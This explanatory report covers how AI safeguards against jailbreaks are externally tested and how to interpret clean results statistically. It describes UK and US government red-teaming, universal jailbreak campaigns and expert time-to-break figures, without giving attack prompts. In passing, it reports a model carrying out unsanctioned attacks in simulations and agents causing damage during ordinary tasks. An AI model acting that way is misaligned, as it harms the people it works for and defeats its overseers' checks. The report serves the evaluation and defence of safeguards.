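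These conditions are still a good standard for judging real programmes. A developer can fairly easily offer a prize for success and choose testers with no stake in the release. A ban on training with the testers' attempts is harder to arrange, because a developer that learns of a weakness will want to use everything it has learned.

### The UK institute

AISI has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down much higher pay at AI companies. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. By Clymer and colleagues' standard, the institute does well on conflicts of interest, although people from the industry may have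 brought some of its assumptions with them.

Developers give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the collaboration: informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. It doesn't mention certifying a model as fit for release. The institute has no regulatory power, and the New York Times reports that it receives no information about how developers train their leading models. In May 2026, AISI added a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

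OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access UK AISI gets when a developer cooperates. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and switched off account bans and some other protections so that they could examine one part of the system at a time. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access, including live classifier scores and models with different levels of protection, from none to full.

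The OpenAI and AISI teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI decided how to handle each one. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of the classifiers. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases of its work with the institutes.

Known attacks are useful for improving safeguards, but retesting with the same attacks is a poor way to grade the result. OpenAI used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement, so a better score shows mainly that the repairs worked against those jailbreaks. To learn how the monitoring handles unfamiliar methods, OpenAI would need attacks it hadn't used for the improvement, preferably from testers whose habits it hadn't already studied.

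OpenAI rightly points out that real attackers, unlike AISI's testers, can't see the monitors' reasoning or have bans switched off, so some of AISI's discoveries would have been much harder for them to make. A success by AISI may therefore make the danger look greater than it is, while a clean result would be unusually strong evidence if the team had enough time.

OpenAI reports that by the end of the period, universal jailbreaks against the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while testers were developing them. The company concludes that its monitoring would probably flag an attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is plausible, but bans were suspended during the exercise, so it did not test how hard it is for a banned attacker to return under another name.

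UK AISI relies on voluntary access, but it has still published work that embarrassed a partner. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. It has also published a method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. However, the New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, so the absence of a published jailbreak is weak evidence that AISI didn't find one.

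### The US centre

The American counterpart began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, housed in NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST (2024) describes the institute as a product of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has worked through voluntary agreements with developers under all three names.

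NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, and allow testing in classified environments with experts from across the government. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suits a capability test but not a safeguard test. So the claim that CAISI evaluated a model before release can be true even if no government tester has attacked the released product's safeguards. CAISI has also tested safeguards, including several versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

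CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent concerned product security rather than prohibited answers, but it shows how easily a team can stop too early. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, testers combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team with only cybersecurity experts, or with one week less to test, might have reported that the two vulnerabilities were harmless.

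Outsiders now see little of the centre's work. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. Evaluations continued internally. In November, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

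Critics quoted in that story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A government institute is independent of the developer but not of the government, and readers can't assess the influence of either on results that stay unpublished.

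### What obliges a developer to let outsiders in

Very little in US federal policy requires AI companies to use external testers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, but MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes this as voluntary. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Guidance that NIST and two security agencies issued in October recommends independent external auditors. That guidance is also voluntary, according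 to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, and it covers AI agents that exceed their instructions, not users seeking prohibited help.

The European Union comes closer to imposing a duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, though they may use their own staff. The European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026 under the act's timetable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 as one way to comply, goes further by committing signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess such models. Signatories may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched properly and could not appoint anyone suitable. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025,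 and show by other means that it complies with the act.

Illinois has opted for audits, through a law known as SB 315. An auditor can check that a test took place and that the developer kept the records and followed its own procedures, without trying to jailbreak the model. An audit is no substitute for skilled attackers, but it could catch the developer in the earlier example that published three clean reports and withheld the fourth, provided the auditor had access to all four.

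Pledges made in September 2026 would place third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord that includes outside auditors. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' implementation.

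Embedded evaluators could have the early access and inside knowledge that make staff useful, without holding shares in the company. But they would work every day with the people whose work they are testing, and might come to share their assumptions. A company that is serious about the pledge could let someone else choose and pay the evaluators, and let the evaluators report a failed safeguard without asking permission. Both pledges are the companies' own promises, so a developer that later dropped the arrangement would not necessarily be breaking the law.

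## Running the test and recording the effort

The developer first freezes one version of the system, so that nobody changes the model, the classifiers or their thresholds until testing ends, and lists the safeguards that are switched on. The testers then run a static test, which uses a fixed list of prompts, and an adaptive test, in which each attempt builds on the answers to earlier ones. Graders score the answers, the testers log their hours, and the campaign ends according to a rule that the developer wrote down before it began. Real campaigns often depart from this procedure, mainly because developers keep improving the safeguards during testing.

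### Freezing the version and listing the safeguards

Four private red-teaming firms spent more than a month attacking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their launch in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test results published with the models, the company kept changing the safeguards during the testing in response to the firms' findings. The version OpenAI launched had therefore faced less than a month of attacks, possibly much less.

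A developer can keep most of the benefit by testing in rounds. It freezes a version for each round, makes repairs between rounds, and starts the full count of testing hours over for the version it intends to launch. The log then has to record which version each tester attacked.

Even small differences between versions are worth checking. In April 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio assessed the biological capabilities of two snapshots of GPT-5.5. The snapshots differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model.

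The list of safeguards matters because products with nearly the same name can have different ones. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal activity and pause an answer while another system checks it, but Luna, the cheapest, does not. OpenAI also ran one set of jailbreak tests without any classifiers, to measure the models' own resistance separately. A sentence such as "GPT-5.6 resisted the jailbreaks" could therefore describe several systems.

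### The static test as a floor

A static test takes little effort, and a developer can repeat it on every new version. A system that answers undisguised requests is unlikely to do better against disguised ones, so the test works as a minimum standard. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes one such test, BioTIER, which mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio credits those models' scores to a combination of safeguards in the model and around it, so a score means little without a list of the safeguards that were active.

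Developers can also use static results to decide where to send the expensive testers. On OpenAI's own fixed sets, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The cyber cases may have been harder, but a developer with those two numbers and a limited budget should probably spend more of it on cyber.

A good static score is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because the developer may have trained the safeguards on similar prompts. OpenAI keeps its test conversations out of the training data, but takes both from the same kinds of sources, including real traffic and artificial conversations. The test prompts may therefore still closely resemble the training prompts, even though none are identical.

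Attackers have no reason to stay near the prompts on the list, and they can react to a refusal. Attackers who adapted to published defences with near-zero failure rates have broken most of them. The 2022 crowdworker study had already suggested the same.

### Adaptive testing by people and by software

In May 2026, The New York Times described four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. They first asked it themselves in various ways. When the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave them a detailed recipe.

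A person may notice that one refusal was less firm than another and form a theory about why. Software can follow up that theory thousands of times, but it searches only where its designers have directed it to. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

Processor hours and human hours belong in separate columns of the log. Nobody knows how many processor hours are equivalent to one human hour, and adding the two together would make almost any campaign look enormous.

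Automated attacks also make grading harder. If an automatic grader wrongly counts one refusal in a thousand as a success, a run of 20,000 attempts produces about 20 false successes. Experts can read those 20 and throw them out. Missing a real success is more dangerous, because it gets filed with thousands of failures that nobody reads. Human graders should therefore also read a random sample of the supposed failures. AISI has developed a statistical framework for checking how reliable automatic graders are.

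The four firms' attacks on GPT-5.6 were graded in two stages. An attack first had to produce prohibited output on several examples, which graders judged against written criteria for biology or cyber. OpenAI then tried the successful attacks on longer tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit software flaws over many steps. This saves a lot of effort, since long tasks are slow and expensive to run. However, an attack suited to long tasks but poor at single questions could fail the first stage, and OpenAI might never try it on the tasks that worry it most.

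### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, a campaign tends to end when the launch date arrives or when the results look good. Stopping when the results look good is worse, because a clean week can occur by chance. Suppose testers break a system in two weeks out of three, on average, and the developer makes an ineffective repair after each success. A developer who stops at the first clean week has about an 87% chance of getting one within five weeks, although the safeguards are no better than at the start.

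A sound rule sets the number of hours for each tester and each subject, and what happens after a success. The simplest choice is to record the success, repair the safeguard and start all the testing hours again from zero. The developer can give extra time to a tester who is close to a success when her hours run out, provided it wrote this into the rule beforehand and doesn't decide case by case.

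AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This makes sense for a static test, where the aim is to estimate a rate. Applying the same idea to an adaptive search would be risky, because results can look stable after three hundred failures in a row, yet nearly every attempt may succeed once the tester finds a method that works.

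### The positive control

Suppose eight testers spend 40 hours each on a new system and none gets past its safeguards. Either the safeguards are strong or the testers are weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. To find out, the developer can run a positive control, which means giving the same testers a system that others have already broken, such as an older model, and recording how many succeed and how quickly.

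If seven of the eight break the older model, typically within three hours, their failure to break the new one is informative. If only one succeeds, after 35 hours, the clean result provides very little evidence about the new system, and the developer needs other testers despite the 320 hours of testing already done.

A helpful-only model can also serve as a control for the requests and the grading, but not for the testers' ability to jailbreak, because it has no safeguards to get past. A careful campaign would include both kinds of control.

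The older model shouldn't be too easy to break. If a tester succeeds in ten minutes with a method from a public forum, that doesn't show how she would do on a system that takes a day of original work to break. It also helps if the testers don't know which system is the control, because they might try harder on the one they know to be breakable and give up earlier on the other.

OpenAI ran a useful check on its own measurements for GPT-5.6. It took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and applied it to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

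| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sol, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The run with blocking switched off shows that the model can do the tasks and that the jailbreak barely reduces its ability, so the drop to 10% and then to 0% must come from the safeguards. But OpenAI had already found this jailbreak and repaired the safeguards with it in mind, so the last line is a static test of one known attack. The system card limits the 0% to "this attack".

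An older model is a useful comparison in static tests too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreaks evidently still work on Sol, a model from two months earlier, so Astra's higher score isn't just a result of the jailbreaks being too old to work on anything. The improvement is real on this set, but it can't be converted into the hours that a new attacker would need.

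### Time to first success

The main measure from an adaptive test is the time to first success, which is the number of hours a tester works before getting an answer or finding a method that meets the test's definition of success. It is more useful than the share of attempts that fail, because an attacker needs only one working method. The hours are also somewhat related to the effort an attacker would need, which a later section discusses.

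The recorded time has to include failed attempts. If a tester spends nine hours on ideas that fail and one on the idea that works, the recorded time is ten hours. What she knew at the start is also worth recording, because a method she brought from an earlier job may have taken her months to develop.

When a campaign ends without a success, the time to first success is known only to be longer than the time spent. A tester who finds nothing in 40 hours might have needed 41 hours or 4,000. Eight such testers work 320 hours in total, but none of them has searched for longer than 40, so the result should include both numbers.

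Mixed results need the same care. If two of four testers break a system's safeguards after 5 and 9 hours, and the other two stop at 40 hours without success, the average successful time is 7 hours. Reporting only that average makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, because it leaves out the two testers who found the system harder. Counting those two as successes at 40 hours would invent results. An accurate summary is that two testers succeeded within 9 hours and two had not succeeded after 40.

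In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI red team, called the time his team needs to jailbreak a system a "pretty rough metric" and said they were working on better ones. Its main weakness is probably that it depends on the testers' skill as well as the system's safeguards. A skilled team makes every system look weaker, and a team that improves from year to year can hide an improvement in the safeguards.

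### What the UK institute has measured

UK AISI has published more figures of this kind than most testers. The best known is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one, the source of the often-quoted "40x".

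The two times measure different work. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing it. On the later system, AISI had to develop a new attack, and the 7 hours include that work. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can read the same public sources, and for that attacker the later system is much harder to break. But the times don't show that its safeguards would take 40 times as long to defeat if both attacks had to be developed from scratch.

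AISI counted an attack as successful when the system complied with a high share of the harmful requests. It warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. It also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

Biological misuse is one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. In his talk, given some time after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Davies compared subjects on a single model. His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. A developer could truthfully quote the 5 hours as evidence of strong safeguards even though a user could quickly jailbreak the same model on another subject.

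The published figures for 2026 concern cybersecurity. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. Developing it took six hours of expert work. In May, The New York Times reported a figure of about six hours for what it called OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot.

GPT-5.6 followed in July, with more safeguards and far more automated testing. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and repair the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers again had inside access, so an outside attacker would probably need longer. Even so, 700,000 hours of automated search had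 not found every jailbreak.

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes, with a public attack | AISI |
| Later system, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new attack | AISI |
| One model, two subjects | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
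| Same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI |

These rows don't support the conclusion that progress is stalling at six or seven hours. The subjects and the testers' access differed, and each row gives a rough time for a particular system, with no indication of how much it would vary between experts. If cyber requests were among those that took 10 minutes in 2025, six hours would be a great improvement, but Davies didn't list the subjects.

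AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, though one might expect a more capable model to better understand what the attacker is doing. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI compared models' scores on a benchmark of hard science questions with how often the attacks succeeded. The R squared was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies describes a slight positive trend, and attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to developers' deliberate investment in them.

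Because this link is weak, a developer can't assume that the successor to a well-defended model will be at least as hard to break, which is a reason to test each release. AISI suggests that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the systems monitoring it haven't kept up.

### Finding the errors in the log

A total of hours can leave out a lot. Suppose a developer summarizes its testing log as "200 hours of expert testing, no successes".

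| Tester | Subject | Version attacked | Hours | What the detailed record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biology | Launch version | 40 | One sustained search |
| B | Biology | Launch version | 40 | Nearly the same prompts as A from the second day |
| C | Biology | Launch version | 40 | Thirteen bans, no search longer than 3 hours |
| D | Biology | Test version with a stricter classifier | 70 | One sustained search |
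| E | Cyber | Launch version | 10 | One sustained search |

D's 70 hours are the largest entry, but we learn the least about the product from them. The version he attacked blocked more than the one customers will use, so some of his failed attempts might succeed after launch. The developer can check whether the test version is stricter by sending the same prompts, including harmless ones, to both versions and seeing whether the test version refuses noticeably more. Replaying D's failed attempts on the launch version would recover part of the value of his work, but not the ideas he would have had if one of them had succeeded.

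Developers sometimes make mistakes in preparing a test version. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier configuration, not the final one.

C's 40-hour record consists of at least fourteen short searches, because each ban cut her off, perhaps just as she was making progress. If the aim was to test the classifiers, the developer should have suspended the bans or replaced the lost time. If the aim was to test the whole system, the bans are part of the result, but the developer should report them as thirteen detections, not as 40 hours of resistance by the classifiers.

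Tester B probably talked to tester A. Sharing ideas often helps testers find jailbreaks faster, but it makes their two failures to find one closer to a single failure than to two. A developer can have people work separately at first, then pool their ideas and mark the change in the log. The same problem can build up over years. OpenAI values red-teaming firms that have worked with it over many launches because they already know its policies and safeguards, but OpenAI may also have learned the firms' habits.

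The subject column shows that the testers spent 190 of the 200 hours on biology. Given what Davies found, this is a serious flaw, because safeguards that take hours to break on biology may take only minutes to break on another subject. The hours can also be uneven within a subject. AISI has seen systems refuse some malicious requests in a subject but answer others without a jailbreak.

This leaves a minimum of 40 hours for one tester on biology and 10 hours for one tester on cyber, plus some hours of partial value from B, C and D. Ten hours is longer than UK AISI needed to break GPT-5.5, but nobody gave E a positive control, so we don't know whether she would have broken GPT-5.5 in that time.

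## Calculating what zero successes shows

If ten testers each attack a system for a week and none gets a prohibited answer, the observed success rate is zero, but an eleventh tester could still succeed. A short calculation gives the highest success rate compatible with ten failures. How much those failures should change anyone's opinion of the safeguards also depends on how often the same testers would fail against weak safeguards. In both cases, the evaluator has to count the trials correctly, which is harder than the arithmetic.

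### The exact bound and the rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single trial succeeds. Assume for now that the trials are independent and that p is the same in each. Each trial fails with probability 1 − p, so all n trials fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 50%, ten trials will all fail about 0.1% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence that p is lower. If p is 10%, ten trials will all fail about 35% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a p of 10%.

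The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten testers, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. Even if one in four such testers could break the system, ten failures in a row wouldn't be very surprising. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public benchmark AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

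The equation can be solved approximately without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to p ≈ 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A decade later, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for series of more than 30 patients.

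| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Useless |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A bound of 25.9% means that if the true rate were 25.9% or more, ten clean trials would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. A developer that wants a stricter standard can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound for ten testers to 36.9%.

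*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye caused none in its first 167 patients, but the upper bound on its risk is still 1.8%, about twelve times the known risk of the old dye. The old dye would also have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients more than three quarters of the time.

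A fall in the bound doesn't show that a developer's safeguards have improved. If a developer ran ten clean trials last year and 520 this year, its bound fell from 25.9% to 0.57%, a factor of 45, only because it ran more trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing such bounds can be incoherent. It also points out that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism in each one, so the combined figure is more cautious than its 95% label implies.

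Showing a real improvement takes far more data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a developer that has halved its failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

### Counting hours instead of trials

Testers often work for different lengths of time, so an analyst may want to count hours of testing. If successes occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on r of about 3/T.

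The eight testers in the earlier example each worked 40 hours, for a total of 320 hours without a success. The bound is 3/320, or 0.94% per hour, which is one success every 107 hours on average. This calculation treats their work as interchangeable with one person searching for 320 hours, or 320 people searching for one hour each.

The hourly success rate is rarely constant, because testers learn. They first find out how the system refuses, and only later combine partial successes into something that works. The rate may also fall when a tester runs out of ideas. Suppose every tester can break a system, but each needs between 45 and 60 hours to do it. If all eight stop at 40 hours, none will have succeeded. A bound of 0.94% per hour then puts the chance that a tester succeeds within 60 hours at no more than 43%, when the true figure is 100%.

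The hourly version also adds nothing for searches of the length the testers ran. At 0.94% per hour, a tester has a 31% chance of succeeding within 40 hours. The ordinary formula gives the same 31% for eight trials of 40 hours each, without assuming anything about how the rate changes during a search. The hourly version does provide a forecast for longer or shorter searches, but that forecast depends entirely on the assumption that the rate is constant.

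The assumption is reasonable for software that draws random variations from a fixed generator. To check it for human testers, a developer could look at how long they took to break an older system. If most of the successes came late, 3/T will make long searches look less dangerous than they are.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound excludes some failure rates, but it doesn't give the probability that the safeguards are weak. That probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test.

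Let q1 be the chance that a trial succeeds against weak safeguards, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against strong ones. A clean result in n trials then has probability (1 − q1)^n if the safeguards are weak and (1 − q0)^n if they are strong. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The evaluator multiplies her prior odds that the safeguards are weak by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth, which would lower a 50% probability of weak safeguards to about 9%.

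Kaur's July 2026 preprint applies this to fixed lists of prompts. If a weak system gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and a strong one to 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 (weak to strong). An evaluator who started with a 50% probability that the system was the weak one should therefore lower it only to 44%. The test is uninformative because even the weak system passes it 59.4% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

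| Harmful answers from the weak system | Chance that 520 prompts come back clean | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

The last column again compares the weak system with one that fails half as often. Its values are larger than those in the column before it because these two systems are quite hard to tell apart.

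Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, as some critics do, and against trusting them too much. Several hundred prompts are plenty if weak safeguards fail on one prompt in a hundred. But the largest of the eight public benchmarks that the preprint examines has 2,100 prompts, so none is big enough to rule out failures that occur once in a thousand prompts, let alone the rarer ones that matter most for weapons.

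How low the ratio must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a system with weak safeguards would be 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, the evaluator should release it only once the odds that it is weak are below 1 to 100. If she starts from even odds, she needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that takes 915 clean prompts if a weak system fails once in 100 prompts, and 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000. If she starts out thinking the system is nine times as likely to be weak as strong, she needs a ratio of about 0.001.

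Prior beliefs can matter more than the data when there are few trials. Winkler and colleagues show this with the new dye. Before seeing any patients, a doctor might think it about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that its risk was under 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, she should be 95% sure that the risk is under 0.11%, far below the rule of three's 1.8%. Doctors who want to start from no opinion can choose between several standard mathematical ways of expressing ignorance, but after ten clean trials, the 95% limits range from nearly zero to 23.8% depending on the choice.

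A confident prior was reasonable for the dye because its long-used predecessor had a known, low risk. A developer might like to use the same argument, since a confident prior makes a short test look much better, but the comparable record for AI safeguards is poor. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has examined. An evaluator who takes that record seriously should start out expecting a determined expert to succeed, and ten clean trials may not change her mind.

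Kaur compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run that contains one harmful answer, and finds that the clean run can be the stronger evidence. This claim needs more care than it gets in the preprint. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence. However, a weak system with that failure rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520, so a run with only one also favours the strong system. Kaur acknowledges this change of direction, but it makes the comparison much less striking, because anyone would expect zero failures to be better evidence of a low failure rate than one failure. The single failure counts against the system and is still outweighed by the clean run only in a narrow band of failure rates, from roughly 1 in 750 to 1 in 375.

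These comparisons concern rates, but a jailbreak that works repeatedly matters no matter how rare it was in the test. Kaur treats it as a separate question whether anyone can get a harmful answer from the system by any method, and no clean result can settle that question.

### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas depend on n, and a developer can make n much larger by choosing a smaller unit to count as a trial. The natural unit is the prompt in a static test and the whole campaign in an adaptive one. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because the prompts are steps in a single search. To run a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different person, or a different random seed if software does the searching, and carry nothing over from the first.

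If the expert's 100 prompts were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3%. Counted as one trial, they give an upper bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Kaur calls this kind of miscounting the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour. The same rule applies to the 700,000 processor hours OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The number of trials is only the number of searches the company started from scratch.

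Fixed lists have a milder version of the same problem. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, or reword one request in 25 ways. If a system refuses one member of such a group, it will probably refuse the others too, so the other 24 refusals add less than 24 new facts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which for groups of m prompts with a correlation of ρ within each group is:

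1 + (m − 1)ρ

A correlation of 0 means that the prompts in a group behave independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always give the same result. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 gives the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%.

This correction is rough. The design effect describes how grouping affects the precision of an average, and Kaur warns against using the reduced number in the exact formula as though it were a real count. A better method is to model the failure rate as varying from group to group. The standard model of this kind, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 1.2% with the same groups and correlation. The shortcut overcorrects here, though both bounds are at least twice the one that ignores the grouping.

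Repeating a prompt raises a similar issue, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured this variation in AI agents that cause damage while carrying out ordinary tasks, which is a different problem from jailbreaks. On one task, a leading model caused damage in 5 of 32 runs and completed the task properly in the other 27. At that rate, one run would have an 84% chance of showing nothing wrong, and five runs would still have a 43% chance. A tester who sends each prompt only once can miss failures in the same way. But five answers to one prompt are related trials, so the developer shouldn't report them as five prompts.

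Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model shows how the number of prompts that drew a harmful answer can get mixed up with the number of harmful answers. Kaur recounts that the company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate at which users receive harmful answers depends instead on how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which the report doesn't give. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the total was probably more than four and almost certainly less than twenty.

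### Telling weak safeguards from strong ones

Testers can lower the likelihood ratio either by using a larger sample or by using a method that nearly always succeeds against weak safeguards and rarely against strong ones.

The strength of the evidence is easier to compare in bits. Each bit halves the odds that the safeguards are weak. A clean result in a single trial provides |log₂[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]| bits, and the bits from independent trials add up.

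If a team would break weak safeguards in 90% of its campaigns and strong ones in 10%, a failed campaign is one ninth as likely against weak safeguards as against strong ones (0.1/0.9). That is 3.17 bits of evidence that the safeguards are strong. If weak systems failed on one in 1,000 prompts from a fixed list and strong ones on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. These are Kaur's illustrative figures, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

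| Test, with no successes | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 |
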